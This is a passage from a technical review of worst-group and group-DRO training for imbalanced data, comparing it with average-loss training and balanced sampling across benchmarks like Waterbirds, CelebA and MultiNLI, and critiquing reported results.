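| True line | 1.75x + 1.25 | 1.75x + 1.25 |
| Minimax over single points | 1.75x + 1.27 | 2.20x + 0.90 |
| Least squares, distinct points | 1.83x + 1.19 | 1.86x + 1.18 |

This is the sensitivity to outliers mentioned earlier, which groups of several points would reduce.

Whether the steep line is better also depends on where the model will be used. On the given data, the published minimax line has an average squared error of about 0.13, compared with 0.05 for the published least-squares line. If 99% of future cases also look like the three copied points, least squares gives better predictions. The least-squares line is still a poor estimate of the true line, because the 500 copies all have the same error and so carry no more information than one point.

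The paper's table of errors is also inconsistent with its printed lines, so the two can't come from the same fits. The paper defines the mean squared error as half the sum of the squared errors in slope and intercept. By that definition, the printed minimax line has an error of 0.00008, but the table lists 0.0154. The least squares line has an error of 0.833, but the table lists 0.8178. The absolute errors don't match either. The minimax line still has the smaller error, by a wider margin than in the table.

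### Seven rare attributes

Shen, Xu and Xue (2020), in *Nonlinear Monte Carlo Method for Imbalanced Data Learning*, followed up with better baselines and larger networks. They first repeated the regression idea with 1,515 points, 1,500 of them from three clusters, and measured both methods by the worst-group loss. This compares the methods on the same loss, but only worst-group training tries to minimise it. Worst-group training converged only slightly faster in this test.

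Their main experiment used seven CelebA attributes: goatee, baldness, necktie, eyeglasses, hat, pale skin and grey hair. Each appears in 2.2% to 7.3% of the images. They trained a simple three-layer network and ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on batches of 200 images. For worst-group training, they split each batch into single-class subgroups and used the quadratic programme to find the direction of each update.

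Two of the baselines also address the imbalance. Down-sampling discards images from the common class until the classes are balanced, and cost-sensitive training gives errors on the rare class more weight. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the seven attributes. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of positive answers that are right and recall is the share of positive cases found. A model that finds no positive cases scores zero.

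| Training method | Three-layer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0% | 65.75% |
| Cost-sensitive | 0% | 77.04% |
| Down-sampling | 73.02% | 74.73% |
| Worst-group | 83.28% | 85.88% |

Worst-group training beat every baseline on average. It was also ahead on every attribute, and by at least a few points with both networks on all but necktie and pale skin. These results are much more convincing than those of the eyeglasses test. But the zeros for cost-sensitive training are odd. Enough extra weight on the rare class should make a network stop ignoring it, so the weights were probably too small or the training failed for another reason. Shen and colleagues do not give the weights they used.

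The worst-group runs in the table had another advantage, which is that half the subgroups in each batch came from the rare class. Shen and colleagues also tried smaller shares, for three of the attributes. With ResNet-18, the F1 scores were:

| Attribute and its share of the data | Average loss | Worst-group, rare share close to the data's | Worst-group, half rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses, 6.5% | 76.5% | 74.0% (5% rare), 80.5% (10% rare) | 88.7% |
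| Baldness, 2.2% | 66.4% | 67.7% (2.5% rare) | 87.8% |
| Grey hair, 4.2% | 66.1% | 75.4% (4% rare) | 90.6% |

When batches resemble the data, worst-group training improves ResNet-18 by about 9 points for grey hair, 1 for baldness and roughly zero for eyeglasses. Filling half of each batch with rare cases adds 8 to 20 points, so most of ResNet-18's improvement on these three attributes depends on the balanced batches. By contrast, the simple network scored zero with the average loss but reached 73% on eyeglasses with worst-group training, even with only 2.5% rare subgroups.

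The number of rare subgroups matters a lot, which suggests that taking the maximum does not balance the classes on its own. A likely reason is noise. In a batch of 200, the rare class has 100 images if it makes up half the batch, but only five if it makes up 2.5%. With only five, the rare class has one noisy average to compare with at least 39 others, and one of those may be the largest by chance.

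The missing experiment is average-loss training on the same half-and-half batches. Down-sampling comes closest, but it also throws away most of the common images, so its lower score could be due to having less data. The results therefore don't show how much of the 11-point gap between down-sampling and worst-group training comes from using the maximum group loss.

Shen and colleagues do not report what share of their test images show baldness, which also affects the score. A detector that is right about 90% of bald people and 90% of everyone else has an F1 score of 90% on a balanced test set. If baldness appears in only 2.24% of the test images, its natural share, the score falls to 29% because most of the detector's positive answers are wrong. To reach the reported score of about 87% at that share, a detector with equal precision and recall could mistake only about 0.3% of other people for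 bald. The ranking of the methods could also change with the share of bald people, since models trained on balanced batches tend to give more false positives.

The paper plots every method's F1 score for eyeglasses against iterations, and the score of ResNet-18 with worst-group training rises fastest. But each worst-group iteration needs a separate gradient for every subgroup, and the plot does not count the extra computing time. The paper also claims a fast convergence rate, of order log(1/ε), arguing that the problem is strictly convex. That problem only finds the direction of a single update, so the rate is not a guarantee about training the network.

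Shen and colleagues then tested how easily an attacker could fool the eyeglasses detectors by changing one or five pixels of an image. For ResNet-18, the one-pixel attack succeeded on 41% of images after down-sampling, 43% after cost-sensitive training and 14% after worst-group training. For the three-layer worst-group network, it succeeded on 2.5%. But all the attacked images showed people with glasses, so a detector biased towards predicting glasses would also be hard to fool. Attacks on faces without glasses would show whether the networks are more robust or just more biased.

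### Credit-card defaults

*Generalized linear models under distribution uncertainty* (Li and Yang, 2026) comes from the same tradition and includes the balanced baselines that the eyeglasses test lacks, although its method is not worst-group training. Li and Yang predict defaults among 30,000 credit-card clients, 22% of whom defaulted. They sort clients by credit limit, let the intercept vary along the list, and use the highest estimated intercept for every prediction, which raises everyone's predicted risk.

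They compare this with plain logistic regression and with two ways of balancing the training data, random under-sampling and SMOTE. SMOTE creates artificial rare examples by interpolating between real ones. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on the two classes.

| Method | Defaulters found | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression | 27% | 0.6189 |
| Under-sampling | 60% | 0.6839 |
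| SMOTE | 61% | 0.6853 |
| Highest intercept | 47% | 0.6864 |

SMOTE achieves 98% of the new method's gain in balanced accuracy over plain logistic regression. The remaining difference of 0.0011 could easily be chance, since the test set has only about 4,400 defaulters. If the study had compared the new method only with plain logistic regression, almost all of the improvement in balanced accuracy would have looked like a benefit of the new theory. The new method leads more clearly on F1 score, at 0.519 against 0.497 for SMOTE, because it raises fewer false alarms.

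### Face detection with every example as its own group

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler tested focused online learning, their algorithm for minimizing the maximum loss over single examples, on a task where the rare cases are not marked as rare. They downloaded 30,000 photographs tagged "face" and used an existing detector to find 32,000 faces. For non-faces, they used 250,000 random rectangles from the same photographs. They scaled every rectangle to 28 by 28 pixels and trained a small convolutional network to tell the two apart.

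Both methods started from the same random parameters and used batches of 64. Average-loss training drew all its examples uniformly, while focused online learning drew only half of its examples that way. After about 30 epochs, focused online learning made no errors on the training set, while average-loss training still had an error of 0.13% after 14,000 epochs. On the test set, the error was 0.14% for focused online learning and 0.35% for average-loss training. With roughly 27,400 test images, that is about 38 mistakes compared with 96, and the choice of test images is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

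When a network gets 99.87% of examples right, a uniform batch of 64 contains a misclassified one only about once in 12 updates. Focused sampling speeds up training because it fills about half of every batch with hard examples. Its tree of weights adds little computation compared with running the network.

The ratio of 30 epochs to 14,000 still exaggerates the difference. Both runs used a learning rate of 0.01 × (1 + 0.0001t)^(−0.75), where t is the step number. If t counts updates, the rate is about 0.0015 after 30 epochs and 0.000016 after 14,000. The learning rates in the longer run then add up to only about nine times those in the shorter run, although it has 467 times as many epochs. Its last updates would have barely changed the model. If the rate had stayed higher, the longer run might have fitted the last examples much sooner, though probably not in 30 epochs.

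A more serious limitation is that Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler had removed every image that a first network misclassified. This filter removed about one face in eight but only one non-face in 60, leaving 28,000 of the 32,000 faces and 246,000 of the 250,000 non-faces. Some of the removed images were presumably mislabelled, but others may have been the kind of unusual faces that the method is supposed to help with.

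The filter also applied to the test set, so the first network, which had the same design and had trained on the average loss, makes no mistakes on either set. It had probably seen many of the same images during training. The 0.35% is therefore what one average-loss run achieved on data that suited the method unusually well. The experiment shows that focused sampling can fit the last few hundred clean examples much faster, and that fitting them can improve accuracy on similar data.

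On the original images, the algorithm would have kept selecting any that were mislabelled. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler suggest a variant that ignores up to K examples, chosen during training, and minimises the largest loss among the rest. The user has to choose K, and the variant could end up ignoring rare faces instead of mislabelled images. They did not test it in these experiments.

AdaBoost, a 1995 method that trains a series of models and gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong, reached zero training error after 20 epochs. Focused online learning needed 27 in the same comparison. The speed-up therefore comes from concentrating on mistakes, which older methods also do. The advantage of focused online learning is that it produces a single network that makes no training errors, while AdaBoost's answer is a weighted vote of ten networks and takes ten times as long to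 compute.

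## Benchmark experiments against average-loss training

Three datasets have become the usual test of whether worst-group training helps large networks. Sagawa and colleagues used them in 2019 to compare group DRO with average-loss training, and later studies repeated the comparison with more tuning and more datasets. On two of the original three datasets, most of group DRO's advantage disappears once the average-loss model is well tuned.

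### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Each dataset contains a misleading cue, a feature that often appears with one label in the training data but does not determine it. Examples that don't fit this pattern form small groups.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land in the background | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) |
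| CelebA | blond hair or not | gender | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" in the second sentence | 1,521 pairs where the second sentence follows and contains one of these words (0.7%) |

The cues differ a lot in strength, based on the group counts in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). In Waterbirds, a model that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly but get every waterbird on land wrong. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so predicting "not blond" for every man is rarely wrong. In MultiNLI, 76% of the sentence pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the others, but only 7% of pairs contain such a word.

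The rare groups are small in the test data too. The worst-group accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues report for CelebA are all multiples of 1/180, which suggests that the test set contains 180 blond men. If so, a difference of one percentage point corresponds to about two photographs.

### When both methods fit the training data perfectly

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on each task, using ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. They tuned the learning rate for average-loss training and used the same one for group DRO. The table gives test accuracy in percent under three kinds of training.

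| Training | Dataset | All examples: average loss | All examples: group DRO | Worst group: average loss | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To near-zero loss | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong weight penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
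| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With the usual settings and long training, both methods correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group. A model with zero loss on every example is optimal for both objectives. The group weights then have no effect, because any weighted sum of zeros is zero.

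The remaining problem is generalisation. The average-loss model correctly classifies all 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land, but its accuracy on the worst group of new images is only 60%. Idrissi and colleagues reproduce this failure in a small simulated problem. One feature is enough to classify almost every example, another is a misleading cue that the model learns faster, and 1,200 more are noise. A model trained on average loss uses the cue for the majority examples and memorises the noise in the rare ones. It fits the training data perfectly, but the memorised noise doesn't help it classify new examples.

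On Waterbirds, group DRO is 17 points ahead of average-loss training in this regime, although Sagawa and colleagues conclude that it brings no improvement. Their conclusion holds for CelebA and roughly for MultiNLI. The standard errors they report elsewhere imply that the worst group in Waterbirds has about 640 test images, which is too few to measure small differences but enough to show that a 17-point gap isn't due to chance in the choice of test images. Many models can fit the training data perfectly, and group DRO may well reach a different one because it gives the rare groups more weight during training.

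### Weight penalties and early stopping

The first remedy is a penalty on large weights, which adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss. Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from the ResNet-50 default of 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. This stopped either method from fitting every training example and made each group's generalisation gap much smaller.

When a model can't fit all its training data, average-loss training leaves the errors in the rare groups, where they add little to the average loss. On Waterbirds, its accuracy on the worst group of training images falls to 35.7%, while group DRO keeps it at 97.5%. Because the generalisation gap is now smaller, much of group DRO's accuracy carries over to new images, and its worst-group test accuracy is 84.6%, compared with 21.3% for average-loss training.

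Early stopping has a similar effect because training ends before the model memorises the rare examples. It also works on MultiNLI, where a stronger penalty did not help. With early stopping, average accuracy is 0.6 to 2.8 points lower under group DRO than under average-loss training. With the penalty, it is 2.3 points lower on CelebA but 0.9 points higher on Waterbirds.

Idrissi and colleagues confirm that group DRO needs regularisation. In their runs, its worst-group accuracy peaked early and then declined. When they allowed only a weak penalty and no early stopping, its average worst-group accuracy across four datasets fell by 10.3 points, to about 70%.

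The largest differences in the table exaggerate the benefit of group DRO, because the regularisation that helps it also harms the average-loss model. On Waterbirds, early stopping lowers the average-loss model's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 6.7%, so anyone who cared about the worst group would choose the unregularised model instead. When each method uses its best setting in the table, group DRO's gains are 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. With early stopping for both methods, the gains are 79, 63 and 12 points.

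### An adjustment for small groups

Even with a strong penalty, the generalisation gap is larger for small groups. In the Waterbirds model trained with group DRO, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, and only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Equal training losses would therefore give unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding an estimate of the gap to each group's loss:

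minimise over θ: max over g of { L_g(θ) + C/√n_g }

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and C is a constant chosen on validation data, which is held back from training to compare settings. The square root comes from theoretical bounds in which the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n_g.

On Waterbirds, C = 2 worked best. It adds 2/√56 = 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group and 2/√3,498 = 0.03 to that of the largest. If training makes the adjusted losses equal, the smallest group's training loss ends up 0.23 lower than the largest group's, which allows for its larger gap between training and test loss. C = 4 corrected too strongly, and the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

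The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 5.9 points, from 84.6% to 90.5%, cutting worst-group errors by more than a third. Average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, the gain was 1.1 points, or two more of the 180 blond men classified correctly, so it could easily be chance. The gaps on CelebA also varied less between groups, so there was less to correct. The adjustment would have no effect on average-loss training, and neither would subtracting the lowest attainable losses.

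### A better-tuned baseline

Sagawa and colleagues also searched a wider range of penalty strengths and numbers of epochs, and chose the final model by validation accuracy. Group DRO beat average-loss training by 27.7 points on Waterbirds, 41.1 on CelebA and 11.3 on MultiNLI.

Idrissi and colleagues ran a wider search, trying 50 random combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight penalty for each method and dataset and running each combination five times. They then chose the combination and epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. Average-loss training reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds, 79.7% on CelebA and 67.6% on MultiNLI.

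In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a third comparison. They tried 16 random settings for each method, then ran each method's best setting three times. The table shows worst-group accuracy for average-loss training, then for group DRO.

| Dataset | Sagawa and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 → 91.4 | 85.5 → 87.1 | 69.1 → 78.6 |
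| CelebA | 47.8 → 88.9 | 79.7 → 86.9 | 62.6 → 89.0 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 → 77.7 | 67.6 → 78.0 | 66.8 → 76.0 |

Idrissi and colleagues trained better average-loss models, which close 79% of the original gap on Waterbirds, 78% on CelebA and 11% on MultiNLI. Group DRO also did slightly worse in their runs on the two image datasets, so the remaining gaps are 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 7.2 on CelebA. The Waterbirds gap is well within the variation between runs, since group DRO's results on that dataset had a standard deviation of 3.4 points.

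The MultiNLI results are the best evidence for group DRO in these experiments. Group DRO beat average-loss training by 9 to 11 points in all three studies, and average-loss training never exceeded 68%, however it was tuned. The balanced baselines in the next section don't match group DRO either.

The settings that made the difference on the image datasets are less clear. Idrissi and colleagues found that every method was most sensitive to the learning rate. Their best average-loss model for Waterbirds used batches of only four images, whereas Yang and colleagues tried batches of 64 to 128 and did not tune the weight penalty. For CelebA, the best average-loss model used a penalty of 0.1, nominally the same strength that gave Sagawa and colleagues a worst-group accuracy of only 37.8%. The penalty alone therefore can't explain that low accuracy.

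The search also provides some evidence about speed. On Waterbirds, the best group DRO model appeared after about 6 epochs and the best average-loss model after about 257. On CelebA, the figures were 15 and 40, and on MultiNLI both methods took about 5. An epoch took about the same time for both methods. But the best epoch is a poor measure of speed, because the average-loss model may have come close to its final accuracy much earlier. The two methods also used different learning rates and penalties. A fairer test would measure how long each method takes to reach a fixed target, as AlgoPerf does.

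### Choosing the model with or without group labels

Idrissi and colleagues trained the well-tuned baseline without group labels, but they used them on the validation data to choose the settings and the stopping point. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell from 73.5% to 57.9% for average-loss training and from 80.5% to 65.6% for group DRO.

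Average-loss training that uses group labels only to choose the model (73.5%) beats group DRO that uses them only for training (65.6%). With a small labelling budget, it is probably better to label the validation set first.

Yang and colleagues found that class labels can largely replace group labels for choosing a model. Across 12 datasets and many training methods, the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class had a worst-group accuracy that was, on average, 2.4 points below that of the best possible choice. Choosing by overall accuracy gave an average shortfall of 10.2 points, and one of 30.9 points on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays from Stanford.

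### Results on twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models covering 20 methods. In their comparison with known groups, they chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on the test set itself. This shows the best each method can do, but it makes the results somewhat optimistic. Over the 12 datasets, average-loss training scored 62.0% and group DRO scored 69.6%.

Three columns of their summary, however, do not match the worst-group accuracies in the detailed results. The table covers the other nine.

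| Dataset | Task | Average loss | Group DRO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | hair colour | 62.6 | 89.0 | +26.4 |
| CheXpert | disease on chest X-rays | 50.2 | 74.5 | +24.3 |
| Waterbirds | kind of bird | 69.1 | 78.6 | +9.5 |
| MultiNLI | relation between sentences | 66.8 | 76.0 | +9.2 |
| CivilComments | toxic online comments | 63.7 | 70.6 | +6.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR | disease on chest X-rays | 68.9 | 74.4 | +5.5 |
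| MetaShift | cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 82.6 | 85.6 | +3.0 |
| NICO++ | objects in six settings | 37.6 | 37.8 | +0.2 |
| ImageNetBG | objects on changed backgrounds | 81.0 | 78.2 | −2.8 |

The average gain on these nine is 9.1 points. The gain is close to zero or negative on the last two, where the test set contains combinations that the training set lacks. Reweighting the training groups cannot make up for missing ones. NICO++ has no training images for some pairs of object and setting. ImageNetBG has no background labels, so group DRO can only treat each class as a group, and the classes are already equal in size.

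The other three datasets are harder to interpret. In MIMICNotes, the task is to predict from clinical notes whether a hospital patient will die. The summary gives 83.1% for average-loss training and 83.7% for group DRO, but the detailed worst-group accuracies are 18.7% and 72.6%. Using the detailed figures for all three datasets raises the average gain across the 12 datasets from 7.6 to 13.0 points.

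Much of the MIMICNotes gain may come from predicting death more often. AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, is 85.3% for average-loss training and 85.0% for group DRO, so the two models rank patients about equally well. They differ in their cut-off for predicting death. The group DRO model's predictions of death are correct 26% of the time, compared with 63% for the average-loss model. Lowering the average-loss model's cut-off might have achieved much the same gain without worst-group training.

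Yang and colleagues also ran the comparison without group labels, so group DRO had to use the classes as groups. The summary averages were then 59.9% for average-loss training and 64.5% for group DRO. This gain depends heavily on CheXpert, where group DRO was ahead by 33 points. Without that dataset, the average gain is 2 points, and group DRO was behind on five of the other 11 datasets. In this setting, they found that existing methods help with misleading cues and imbalanced classes, but do little for rare attributes and nothing for attributes missing from training.

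### Testing on new kinds of data

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark whose datasets each contain several domains, such as photographs, paintings and sketches of the same objects. The model trains on all but one domain, and the score is its average accuracy on the one left out. Group DRO treats the training domains as its groups. Its guarantee covers any mix of those groups but not a new domain, so there is little theoretical reason to expect it to beat average-loss training on this benchmark.

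Group DRO, which trains on the worst group's loss, shows no gain in average accuracy over average-loss training in two papers' benchmark results. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) gives 70.9% for average-loss training and 70.1% for group DRO over six datasets, using figures from DomainBed's official repository. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) gives 63.3% and 60.9% over five datasets. Four datasets appear in both papers with identical results, so the two comparisons are not independent. Over the seven distinct datasets, the averages are 66.6% for average-loss training and 64.8% for group DRO.

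Most of the difference comes from DomainNet, where group DRO scores 33.3% and average-loss training 40.9%. One of DomainNet's domains consists of quick doodles, which are hard to recognise. Group DRO may have put most of its weight on this domain even though its loss could not fall much further. Using excess losses should fix this problem.

DomainBed results also depend on how the model is selected. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared nine methods under the same conditions, and average-loss training matched the best of them. Its average accuracy was 67.0% when the model was selected by its accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, but 63.8% when it was selected by leaving out one training domain at a time. This 3.2-point difference is larger than the gap between average-loss training and group DRO.

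Group DRO might do better with different groups, because the labels supplied with a dataset may be the wrong way to divide it. *Automated Domain Discovery from Multiple Sources to Improve Zero-Shot Generalization* (2021) also finds that group DRO often does worse than average-loss training on new domains when the groups are the supplied domains. But a modified group DRO clearly beats average-loss training when the algorithm sorts the training images into new groups, which can split a domain.

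A third kind of test keeps the same sources but changes their link with the labels. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) give the example of finding mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. If one site supplied mostly high-risk patients for training, a model may learn to recognise that site's style and later overestimate substance abuse there. They resample the data to set the strength of this link and compare 19 methods, including group DRO and average-loss training. They find average-loss training is vulnerable to such changes, and removing the link from the training data remains a strong baseline. All the methods train on mini-batches with equal numbers of examples from each source, so even the average-loss runs include some balancing.

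The size of the gains also depends on the choice of datasets. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to contain a misleading cue. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, includes only those where average-loss training does much worse after the shift. Average gains on such benchmarks probably overstate what group DRO would add on a typical dataset.

### The effect of the pretrained model

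ResNet-50 and BERT are old models, and a better pretrained model can by itself raise worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, on Waterbirds with the average loss. Worst-group accuracy was 51.2% after pretraining on 1.2 million labelled images, 69.9% after 14 million, and 82.7% after 3.6 billion Instagram photographs with hashtags. The total gain of 31.5 points is larger than the gain from group DRO on any of the nine datasets above.

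More pretraining data does not always help as much. On CheXpert, the same three models scored 40.4%, 47.5% and 48.7%, perhaps because pretraining on Instagram photographs helps little with X-rays. Two versions pretrained to match images with captions scored only about 40% on Waterbirds, although one was trained on more than two billion images. Language models also differ widely. With average-loss training on CivilComments, BERT scored 66.2% and GPT-2 scored 14.7%.

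Yang and colleagues did not run group DRO in this experiment. It could help a strong pretrained model less, because such a model has fewer errors left in the rare groups, or more, if the model already has the right features and only needs to rely on them instead of the cue.

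## Comparison with balanced sampling and fixed weights

Group DRO and balanced sampling both give rare groups more weight than average-loss training does. Group DRO keeps adjusting the weights as the losses change, while balanced sampling keeps them fixed. If both methods reach the same worst-group accuracy, the gain comes from the extra weight on rare groups, and taking the maximum over group losses adds nothing. The eyeglasses experiment had no balanced-sampling run, so it could not test this.

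### When fixed weights give the same model

Sagawa and colleagues prove that fixed weights can be enough in theory if every loss is convex and the parameters stay within a bounded convex region. There is then some set of weights for which the worst-group solution also minimises the weighted loss. The proof uses duality, which allows the minimum and the maximum to trade places:

min over θ of max over q of (q₁L₁ + … + qₖLₖ) = max over q of min over θ of (q₁L₁ + … + qₖLₖ)

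On the left, the weights respond to the model, and on the right, the model responds to the weights. Responding is an advantage, so the right side can never exceed the left. With convex losses the two are equal. Call their common value V, write θ* for the worst-group solution and q* for the weights that reach the maximum on the right. Then:

1. Under the weights q*, no model has a weighted loss below V, because V is the minimum over all models.
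2. Under the same weights, θ* has a weighted loss of at most V, because its largest group loss is V and a weighted mean cannot exceed its largest value.

So θ* has a weighted loss of exactly V, the lowest possible.

In the earlier example with a constant output p, the right weights are one half for the positive group and one half for all the negative groups together, so balancing the classes gives the worst-group answer immediately. But suppose noise in the positive group's labels adds 0.1 to its loss at every p. The losses are now (1 − p)² + 0.1 and p², and both equal 0.3025 at p = 0.55. The best p still equals the positive group's weight, so that weight has to be 0.55. Balanced classes would give p = 0.5 and a loss of 0.35 in the positive group, because balancing corrects for a group's size but not for its difficulty.

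Even the right fixed weights may not lead to the worst-group solution, because the weighted loss can have several minimisers. Suppose two groups have losses θ and 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The worst-group solution is θ = 0.5. With equal weights, the weighted loss is 0.5 for every θ, so training could stop at θ = 0, where the second group has a loss of 1. With any other weights, the minimiser is either θ = 0 or θ = 1. The right weights do give the worst-group solution when the weighted loss has only one minimiser, as in the squared-loss example.

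Finding the weights is also hard. They depend on θ*, so computing them means solving the worst-group problem first, and Sagawa and colleagues conclude that reweighting is then no easier than group DRO. Searching by trial and error takes many training runs, and the number grows quickly with the number of groups. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 286 combinations to try for four groups and 3,003 for six.

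### When no fixed weights work

For non-convex losses, there may be no fixed weights that give the worst-group solution. Sagawa and colleagues show this with two equally common data points, z₁ and z₂, and one parameter θ between 0 and 1. One value, θ₁, fits z₁ well and z₂ badly, and another, θ₂, does the reverse. The worst-group solution θ* is a compromise with a loss of 0.6. For simplicity, the table sets the loss on a well-fitted point to zero.

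| Parameter | Loss on z₁ | Loss on z₂ | Worst loss | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| θ* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| θ₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

At θ*, the weighted loss is 0.6 for any weights. One of the two points always has a weight of at least 0.5, so fitting only that point gives a weighted loss of at most 0.5. Any fixed weights therefore lead to θ₁ or θ₂, where the worst loss is 1.

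This cannot happen if both losses are convex. At the midpoint between θ₁ and θ₂, each loss would then be at most 0.5, so a compromise with a loss of 0.6 would not be the best available.

The counterexample may matter less for neural networks than it seems to. Sagawa and colleagues note that, under some conditions, there are weights for which θ* is at least a stationary point of the weighted loss. Gradient training generally guarantees only a stationary point, so training with fixed weights could still reach a robust network even if that network does not minimise the weighted loss. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens.

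### Balanced sampling on the original benchmarks

Sagawa and colleagues ran this comparison on their own three datasets. Their balanced baseline samples every group with equal probability, and they searched over the same weight penalties and epochs for it as for the other two methods.

| Dataset | Worst group: average loss | Worst group: balanced sampling | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
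| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Balanced sampling achieves 88% of group DRO's gain on Waterbirds and 86% of it on CelebA. The gaps of 3.4 and 5.6 points are at most about two standard errors. Group DRO also had one more setting to tune, the adjustment for small groups. This adjustment added 5.9 points on Waterbirds, which could account for group DRO's whole lead there.

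On MultiNLI, balanced sampling did worse than average-loss training, both on the worst group and on average (81.2% against 82.8%). Sagawa and colleagues think it overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. (They write that the rare group's training accuracy became extremely low, but presumably mean its loss.)

Balanced sampling raises the smallest group's weight about 23-fold on MultiNLI, from 0.7% to 16.7%. The increase is similar on Waterbirds (21-fold) and CelebA (29-fold), where balanced sampling worked well, so the size of the increase can't fully explain the weaker results on MultiNLI.

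### Four datasets with more tuning

Idrissi and colleagues focused on balancing. Besides balanced sampling, they tested subsampling, which discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest. They did this once, before training, which left 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, 3.4% of CelebA, 4.4% of MultiNLI and 19% of CivilComments.

Each method went through the wide search of settings described earlier. The table shows the mean worst-group accuracy for the best combination.

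| Dataset | Average loss | Class-balanced sampling | Group-balanced sampling | Subsampled groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 86.1 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 68.0 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 | 67.5 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |
| Mean | 73.5 | 76.2 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the highest mean, but only because of MultiNLI. Over the other three datasets, group DRO and group-balanced sampling both average 81.3%, and subsampling averages 82.2%. Among the methods that train with group labels, the only statistically significant difference was group DRO's lead on MultiNLI.

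Balancing the classes needs no group labels during training and still gains 2.7 points over average-loss training. It also beats Just Train Twice, a method that trains one model briefly, then trains a second on data that repeats the examples the first got wrong. Just Train Twice averaged 74.1% and took almost twice as long per epoch. Subsampling the classes did poorly, at 69.6%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that it can discard many of the few examples in the rare groups.

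The best Waterbirds accuracy in the table came from training on only 224 photographs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that either the tasks are too easy or the methods that keep all the data do not make good use of it.

### Why subsampling needs less regularisation

Fixed weights and subsampling both balance the groups, but they behave differently in models that can fit every example. Idrissi and colleagues explain this with logistic regression on data that a linear rule can separate. Without regularisation, training converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the examples closest to it. Changing the weights of those examples does not move the boundary as long as every weight stays positive, but removing some of them usually does.

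Their deep networks followed the same pattern. With only a weak penalty and no early stopping, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group-balanced sampling, slightly more than for group DRO, but by only 1.5 points for subsampling. Someone with little time for tuning should probably try subsampling first, as Idrissi and colleagues recommend.

### Training time

The median time per epoch was 39 minutes for both average-loss training and group DRO, 33 for group-balanced sampling and 5 for subsampling. The short epochs are short mostly because they have fewer examples, so time per epoch doesn't show how long a method needs to reach a good model. The number of examples processed up to the best epoch is a better measure. The table gives this number in thousands, assuming that an epoch of balanced sampling draws as many examples as the dataset contains.

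| Dataset | Average loss | Group-balanced sampling | Subsampled groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 6,478 | 1,009 | 45 | 2,507 |
| Waterbirds | 1,234 | 14 | 39 | 29 |
| MultiNLI | 948 | 412 | 51 | 1,113 |
| CivilComments | 753 | 807 | 163 | 1,130 |

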